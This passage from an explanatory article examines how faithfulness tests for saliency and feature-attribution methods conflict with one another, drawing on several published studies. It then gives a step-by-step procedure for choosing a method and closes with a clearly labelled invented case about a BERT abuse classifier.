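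Their convolutional network contains ReLUs, and Guided Backpropagation still matched the gradient (0.875 for both on sentence pairs). But that network has only one convolutional layer, so the method can alter the gradient in far fewer places than in a deep image network. The difference between text and images is probably less important, because Guided Backpropagation responded to random weights in an image detector without ReLUs.

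The tests also measure different properties. Of the five that Atanasova and colleagues averaged, only rationale consistency compares trained models with random ones, so a method could do badly on the randomisation test and still get a good average. Running both tests on one deep ReLU network for text would show how much of the conflict remains.

### Conflicts on the same model

Other conflicts arise between tests of the same maps from the same model, so the architecture can't explain them. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain a classifier's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked the methods by sufficiency and by the smallest share of top-ranked words whose deletion changes the predicted class.

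| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by words needed to change the class |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |

The two tests rank five of the six pairs of methods in opposite order, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.67. This result comes from a single sentence, chosen to illustrate the problem.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues measured such conflicts on 10,000 small photographs. They applied four saliency methods to one convolutional network and added an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. The first test deletes up to 100 pixels, starting with the highest-scored, and averages the drop in the model's confidence. The second is a variant that starts with the lowest-scored pixels, so a small drop is good. The third changes one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels'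 scores with the changes in output.

The table shows how strongly the results of two tests correlate across the photographs (Spearman's rho).

| Tests compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel test and highest-first deletion | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first deletion | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Highest-first deletion with average or random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

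The positive correlation in the middle row means that the two tests conflict, because a large drop in the model's score is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are removed first. Some of the correlation probably comes from the photographs themselves, since the score for a prediction that the model is unsure of may drop sharply whichever pixels are removed first.

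The average results also conflict. When deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient times input ranked first in highest-first deletion and last in lowest-first deletion. The edge detector was among the best in lowest-first deletion. It gives flat areas low scores, so lowest-first deletion removes them early, and replacing a flat area with the average colour removes little information. Because an edge detector doesn't use the model, its high ranking makes this a poor test of whether a map reflects the model.

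Changing only the filler changed the winner of highest-first deletion. Gradient times input won with the average colour, and SHAP won with random colours, though both versions of the test are meant to measure the same thing.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each test ranks the methods consistently from one photograph to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance-level agreement. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. Leaving out the edge detector lowered that value to 0.37. The method that scores best on average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular photograph. Some of the variation could reflect real differences in how well a method suits each picture.

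The study covers a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended it to 14 saliency methods and eight image datasets. They describe most correlations between different tests as relatively low. Versions of one test with different fillers correlated at 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet, so they advise choosing a sensible filler instead of trying many. But with a correlation of 0.7, a different method can still rank first, as in the earlier study, and trying a second filler takes little extra work.

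The two studies disagree about whether the order of deletion matters. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between highest-first and lowest-first scores, which means agreement under their definitions, and suggested running only one of the two. They tracked logits, while Tomsett and colleagues tracked probabilities, which hardly change when a model is very confident. That may explain the difference, but a tester who can't rule out a reversal should run both orders.

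Gevaert and colleagues also give a reason not to choose a method based on test results from someone else's data. Deep-SHAP scored better than DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet pictures by most tests, but DeepLIFT scored better on most handwritten digits by almost every test.

### A disagreement that comes from agreement

On tabular data, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found little consensus among three tests. They compared 12 combinations of method and baseline, along with random scores, on five datasets. The tests were:

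- **Ablation**, which alters features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's performance falls.
- **PGI**, which makes random changes to the top $k$ features and measures how far the prediction moves.
- **Bottleneck distance**, which compares the overall shape of two sets of explanations. A method's score is its average distance from all the other methods, and a small distance is good.

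The paper lists the three combinations that rank highest on each test for each dataset. Ablation and PGI have the same top three, in the same order, on all five datasets. Only four of the 15 top-ranked combinations for bottleneck distance match theirs, about as many as would match by chance.

Bottleneck distance is another way of evaluating methods by agreement, because it gives a method a better score for resembling the others. Barr and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for faithfulness, and that it would probably favour a poor method if most of the candidates were poor. The conflict at the top of the rankings is therefore between agreement and the two tests that run the model, ablation and PGI. According to the paper, those two tests differ lower in their rankings, so they aren't interchangeable.

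PGI also depends heavily on its settings. For Integrated Gradients on a spam dataset, one baseline scored best up to $k=11$, another from 12 to 41, and a third after that. With one kind of random change, random scores even did better on PGI than a real explanation.

### Testing the tests

When tests conflict, an obvious response is to find out which of them work. Barr and colleagues did this with a logistic regression, whose correct explanations they knew. They made the explanations steadily worse by shuffling a growing share of them among the rows of the data. Ablation scores worsened steadily, as they should. Bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled more than half of the rows, and PGI didn't change consistently as the explanations got worse.

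This is a good check, but it needs a model simple enough to have known explanations. Chan and colleagues instead measured how often a test rates a real method's map as better than random scores. On BERT, comprehensiveness did so 77% of the time and sufficiency 74%. The rate was only 8% for a test that checks whether deleting the top word changes the class, mainly because a single deletion rarely changes it, which leaves the map and the random scores tied.

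Comprehensiveness failed to rate real saliency maps above random scores in almost a quarter of cases, even though this is a minimal requirement. Some of those verdicts may be correct, because the real maps included gradients averaged into one score, which can make a method perform very badly.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example in which one faithfulness test ranks the gradient method first of three and another ranks it last. Its framework, MetaQuantus, evaluates tests without needing correct explanations. It applies the kind of check that produced the reliability scores for the versions of the randomisation test. A test's results should stay stable when a small disturbance leaves the prediction almost unchanged, and they should change when the disturbance is severe.

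Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that MetaQuantus measures whether a test is reliable, but not whether the test measures what it is supposed to. For example, a test could score every saliency map by its correlation with Integrated Gradients. The results could well be stable under small disturbances and change when the weights are randomised, so the test might get a high reliability score even though it only measures agreement with another method. A low score can be a reason to drop a test, but a high score isn't enough to justify using one.

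### What the conflicts rule out

Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests because saliency methods disagree with each other. The tests also disagree, which is an objection with some force, but their conflicts can be more informative because each test measures a specific property. For example, a car can pass a brake test and fail an emissions test, and both results are useful. A low correlation between two saliency methods doesn't identify any property that either method lacks.

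In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrite eight tests in a common form and find that the tests check different claims. Some check whether the scores predict changes in the output, some whether removing the top features lowers the output, and some whether the top features alone are enough to keep it high. An explanation that only highlights words doesn't specify which of these claims it makes, so the choice of which claim to test has to depend on how the explanation is used.

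American credit law, for example, requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance offers two ways to find them: a lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for credit history. People who barely passed average 24 and 18, so the main reason is credit history. All applicants average 35 and 15, so the main reason under the second method is income. Both answers are correct, but an applicant who wants to know how to pass next time needs the comparison with people who barely passed.

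The argument is persuasive for conflicts such as comprehensiveness against sufficiency, but it covers less than it seems to. Shanklin and colleagues include only tests that use the model's outputs on altered inputs and leave out those that retrain the model, which partly guarantees that the tests share a standard. They also leave open whether the choice of filler for deleted pixels is part of the question or a source of error. If two fillers rank different saliency methods first and the user has no reason to prefer either filler, the conflict is as unhelpful as one between the saliency methods themselves.

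A single overall score is hard to defend because it depends on which tests are averaged, and there are many to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the tests in their review into 41 groups. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that tests with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods alike, and warns that using a small selection of tests can bias the outcome. If three of five tests delete features step by step, the average mostly reflects how well a method does on deletion tests.

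### A procedure for choosing a method

A team that has to rely on saliency maps can take the tests in this order:

1. **State the question.** Write down which change to the input the team cares about, and what counts as an effect.
2. **Fix the settings.** Choose the tests, fillers and number of top words before seeing any results.
3. **Measure the noise.** Run each method twice with different random seeds.
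4. **Randomise the weights.** Drop any method whose ranking hardly changes.
5. **Plant a cue like the suspected one.** Train a copy of the model on it and see how highly each method ranks it.
6. **Run deletion tests on the original model.** Compare every result with deleting the same number of random words.
7. **Report the results separately.** Say which test bears most closely on the question, and why.

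Fixing the settings early also keeps a team from choosing the ones that give the result it prefers. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, warn that people can exploit the freedom to choose a test's settings, because no correct explanations exist to show which settings are best.

For the written record, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report saliency scores. It grows out of five choices that determine what a score means:

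- what it means for a feature to be missing
- the reference input
- the path from the reference to the input
- the way the method alters the input
- the quantity that the method passes back through the network

Some choices apply only to certain methods. For a text classifier, the record should also state which saved weights were used, whether the output explained was a logit or a probability, and how each gradient was reduced to one score.

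### An invented case

All the figures in this case are invented. A company uses a fine-tuned BERT model to flag abusive comments. The model flagged "As a deaf customer I hate these broken lifts", and the moderators suspect that it treats words about disability as abusive when an angry word is nearby. Last month it flagged 4,000 comments that contain a disability word.

The team wants to know which of these comments would have passed with a neutral word in place of the disability word ("new customer" for "deaf customer"). Someone has to write each replacement by hand, and 4,000 are too many, so the team wants a saliency method that can shortlist the comments in which the disability word is among the top two.

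It considers four methods and records their settings. For the planted test, it trains a copy of the model on comments in which one made-up token signals "abusive" only if a second made-up token is also present. The comments average 20 tokens, so when both planted tokens are present, random scores have a precision of 0.10.

| Test (invented results) | Gradient times input, L2 | Gradient, L2 | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
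|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau between two runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Tau between trained and randomised model | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Precision at 2, planted pair | – | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Drop after deleting the top two | – | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | – | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Gradient times input is eliminated at the randomisation step because its ranking barely changed when the team randomised every layer above the embeddings. The ranking has a correlation of 0.80 with a ranking by embedding length, which explains the small change, since the randomisation left the embeddings intact.

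Each of the remaining three methods ranks first on one test. If the team averaged their ranks over the last three rows, all three would tie at 2.0, and the average would hide which method did best on each test, which the team needs to know.

The planted-pair test comes closest to the question, because the moderators suspect a combination of two words. The gradient scores 0.08 higher than LIME on this test. The team trains the planted model twice more to check whether that lead is luck. Over the three training runs, the gradient scores 0.88 to 0.93 and LIME scores 0.79 to 0.86, so the lead is probably real.

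LIME does best on the deletion test, but that result counts for less because LIME computes its scores by deleting words. Integrated Gradients does best when only the top two words are kept, which would matter for a tool that shows moderators the shortest excerpt that still triggers a flag. The team isn't building such a tool, so it chooses the gradient.

The gradient puts the disability word in the top two in 1,000 of the 4,000 comments. The team writes replacements for 300 of these, and 171 (57%) are no longer flagged. It does the same for 300 of the other 3,000 comments, and six (2%) are no longer flagged. Scaled up, these rates give about 570 affected comments among the 1,000 on the shortlist and 60 among the 3,000 off it, so the shortlist contains roughly 90% of them. The true share could be nearer 80%, because the estimate for comments off the shortlist rests on only six cases.

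This last check is the most valuable step because it answers the team's question with natural sentences on the model in use, and it doesn't depend on any saliency method being right. If the two groups of 300 had given similar percentages, the team should have abandoned the shortlist, however well the gradient scored in the table.

### Where agreement still helps

The company's team can compare rankings for several purposes without assuming that agreement proves a method right. For example, the tau of 0.74 between two LIME runs shows that LIME needs more samples before anyone relies heavily on its ranking of words.

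A team might also compare methods to find out whether one can substitute for another. Suppose the gradient and LIME share only 55% of their top two words on the flagged comments. Switching to LIME would replace many of the comments on the shortlist, so the team can't treat the methods as interchangeable or apply the 90% estimate to LIME.

The team can also save the gradient maps for a few hundred comments and recompute them after every software update. If the weights and settings are the same, tau between the saved and new maps should be 1. A lower value would suggest that a default has changed, perhaps from the gradient of the logit to the gradient of the probability.

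The team can use disagreement between methods to choose which comments to examine next. If LIME ranks the disability word among the top two words in 200 comments that the gradient method left off the shortlist, those comments are sensible candidates for the next batch of handwritten replacements.
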